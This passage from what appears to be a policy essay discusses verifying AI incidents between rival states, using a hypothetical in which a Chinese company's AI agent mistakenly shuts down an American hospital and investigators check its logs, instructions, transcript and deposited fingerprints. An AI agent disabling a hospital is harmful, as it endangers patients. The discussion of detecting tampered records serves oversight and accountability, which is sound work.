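However, the sceptics' strongest cases concern the use of force, where accepting the facts means admitting guilt. After an ordinary accident, other countries often want to know whether the equipment is safe because they use it too. Governments also do not always need a joint account to act. China grounded the 737 MAX while the American regulator still considered it safe to fly.

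The sceptics have a point, because an AI accident may be hard to tell from an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down an American hospital by mistake, officials in Washington might suspect Chinese military hackers. Beijing could send an alert within hours, but the alert could be a cover story for a real attack.

The Americans would need evidence they could check for themselves. The Chinese company could supply the times of the agent's actions, the addresses it used and the commands it ran, and American investigators could compare them with the hospital's logs. A match would identify the agent but would not prove that nobody had told it to attack. The investigators would also need the agent's instructions and transcript, and a way to tell whether anyone had altered them. Digital fingerprints of these records could reveal changes, but only if the company was already depositing such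 fingerprints with a body both governments trusted when the incident happened.
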